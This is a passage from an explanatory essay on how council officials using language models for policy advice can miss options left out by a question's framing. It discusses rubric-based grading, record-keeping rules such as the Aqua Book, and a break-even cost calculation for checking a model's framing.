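Fourie and colleagues want officials to check for fairness when collecting, interpreting, synthesising and drafting. This check comes closest to a test for an incomplete frame, but they present it mainly as a remedy for gaps in the training data. An official who follows it might check that a memo mentions disabled people and migrants and then stop. She might also miss a gap that her own question caused. If she asked the model only how to rehouse people sooner, it could leave out eviction prevention because her question excluded it, even if the training data covered it.

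None of the five principles requires an official to keep her prompts or try another framing. The paper's own disclosure lists the stages at which a model helped, but not the prompts. That is probably enough for a short paper on good practice, but readers of a recommendation on a council's budget would need to see the prompts too. The statement "a language model assisted with drafting" could describe a memo with a balanced list of options or one that considered only treatment.

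### High scores and missing reasoning

Organisations that test models for policy work often grade the outputs. In *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, a trial registered for 2024, participants completed two fictional public service tasks with AI and two without, and external public servants graded the answers against a rubric. A rubric makes grades comparable, but graders can use it to detect a missing remedy only if its writer thought to include that remedy.

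In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) discuss this problem using two cases from their own work, one on coding qualitative material and one on summarising policy. They report that plausible or high-scoring outputs may still diverge from the reasoning and interpretation of context that policy tasks require. They also describe misalignment among the human evaluators. They propose evaluating the process as well as the product, and fitting the evaluation to people's roles. The paper is preliminary, and two cases cannot show how common the problem is.

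A good score can mislead. For example, a hypothetical rubric for summaries of the legal help trial might give a point each for the sample, the result, the uncertainty and a clear recommendation. A model's summary could earn all four points without addressing whether the council's courts work like those in the trial. A housing lawyer would probably raise that question first, while a finance officer might give the summary full marks because it states the cost per home saved. Averaging their scores would hide why they disagree, and that reason is more useful to the council than the average.

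### What officials need to keep doing themselves

The Institute for Government argues that the policymaker's key role will be to supply knowledge that a model lacks. Its example is a policy to make hospitals more efficient. A model can summarise the published research, but an official also needs to know which targets hospitals are gaming and how doctors and nurses would react to a change. In homelessness policy, a shelter manager might know that tenants arrive because a particular court hears their cases before they can get advice, but a model can't include this if nobody has written it down.

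The Institute also expects officials to edit models' drafts, select from long lists of options and question the trade-offs. It compares this with checking another official's work. The comparison holds for factual mistakes but is weaker for omissions, because a colleague can explain why they left something out and a model often can't.

This kind of checking requires expertise that may be harder to acquire when officials use models. Junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which is the work models do fastest. An official who has never read a stack of eviction cases is less likely to notice when a memo leaves them out. The Institute suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff, having senior officials teach them more directly, or sending them to work in front-line services first. It favours starting with reserved tasks, which are easy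 to introduce but less efficient, while piloting the bolder ideas.

The order of work may matter too. In the writing experiments, suggestions often arrived before people had finished thinking. An official can avoid this by writing down the problem, the likely causes and the options before she opens the chatbot. She can then use that list for a coverage check. Bhat and colleagues recommend that software designers create a similar separation by showing suggestions that could change a text's direction less often, outside the main text and with alternatives. No one has yet tested either measure with officials.

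### What official rules put on record

British rules already require some of the necessary records, although they were not written with chatbots in mind. The *Green Book* stages described earlier leave a record of a proposal's objectives and longlist. Under the *Aqua Book*, the government's guidance on producing quality analysis, first published in 2015, the person who commissions an analysis agrees the question with the analysts, who are expected to document their assumptions and checks. The guidance also separates verification, which tests whether an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. Fact-checking a memo resembles verification, while asking whether the memo addresses the right problem is closer to validation.

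A council could reasonably include chatbot prompts among the assumptions it documents. Otherwise the file may contain a problem definition and a longlist of options with no sign that a chatbot produced both from one leading question.

American federal rules have focused on the models that agencies buy. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements. A model that omits tenancy law by accident, or because the official's question directed it to other issues, could therefore comply.

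Rules also help only if officials know about them. More than half of the workers Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed thought there was too little guidance on AI, and few knew their own country's guidelines. In the European countries, 65 per cent of workers used generative AI, but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI. Many officials were apparently using chatbots on their own initiative, so departmental reviewers might never see the prompts.

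A useful record could fit on half a page:

- the decision, and the definition of the problem that the official started from;
- the exact prompts, the attached documents, the model and the date;
- any other frames she tried, and what changed;
- the options she or the model left out, with her reasons.

Most of this is already in the chat history, so saving it takes a few minutes. The last item takes longer because she has to look for what is missing, but it is also the most likely to improve the advice.

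### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a model's framing uses up some of the time the model saves. Public Finance's *AI trial suggests civil servants could free up two weeks of work* (2025) reports that British civil servants who used AI for routine tasks freed up two working weeks a year, or about 75 hours. An official who spent 20 minutes a day questioning the framing of routine emails would use up that saving in 225 working days. If she instead made three thorough checks of ten hours each, she would keep 45 hours.

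The share of time saved may also be smaller than the share of text a model writes. In the social media experiment, people with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because they had to read its suggestions.

Whether a check pays depends on how likely the frame is to be wrong and how much a wrong decision would cost. The break-even probability is:

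break-even probability = cost of the check / (chance that it finds the fault × loss it would prevent)

In the invented city, a council that considers only faster rehousing ends up with 100 more homeless people than necessary. If temporary accommodation costs the council £10,000 a year for each of them, the total is £1 million a year. A ten-hour check at £40 an hour costs £400. If the check has an even chance of exposing a faulty frame, it pays for itself as long as the probability of a fault exceeds 400 / (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 0.08 per cent. Nobody knows how often models' frames lead councils to the wrong programme, but the threshold is so low that the council doesn't need a precise estimate. Even a £4,000 exercise with a full framing test and tenant interviews would break even at 0.8 per cent.

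Checking the framing is harder to justify for an email telling a resident when a shelter opens. Suppose a 15-minute check costs £10 and a badly framed reply would waste £20 of someone's time. With the same even chance of finding a fault, the check would break even only if every reply were faulty. The official should confirm the opening hours and send the email.

Some routine documents have large effects because the council uses them many times. A standard letter to tenants who have received an eviction notice may take ten minutes to draft, but if it explains how to apply for a shelter and omits free legal help, 2,000 households could receive the same incomplete advice. The council can check the template once with a housing lawyer and a few tenants, and again when the law or the service changes.
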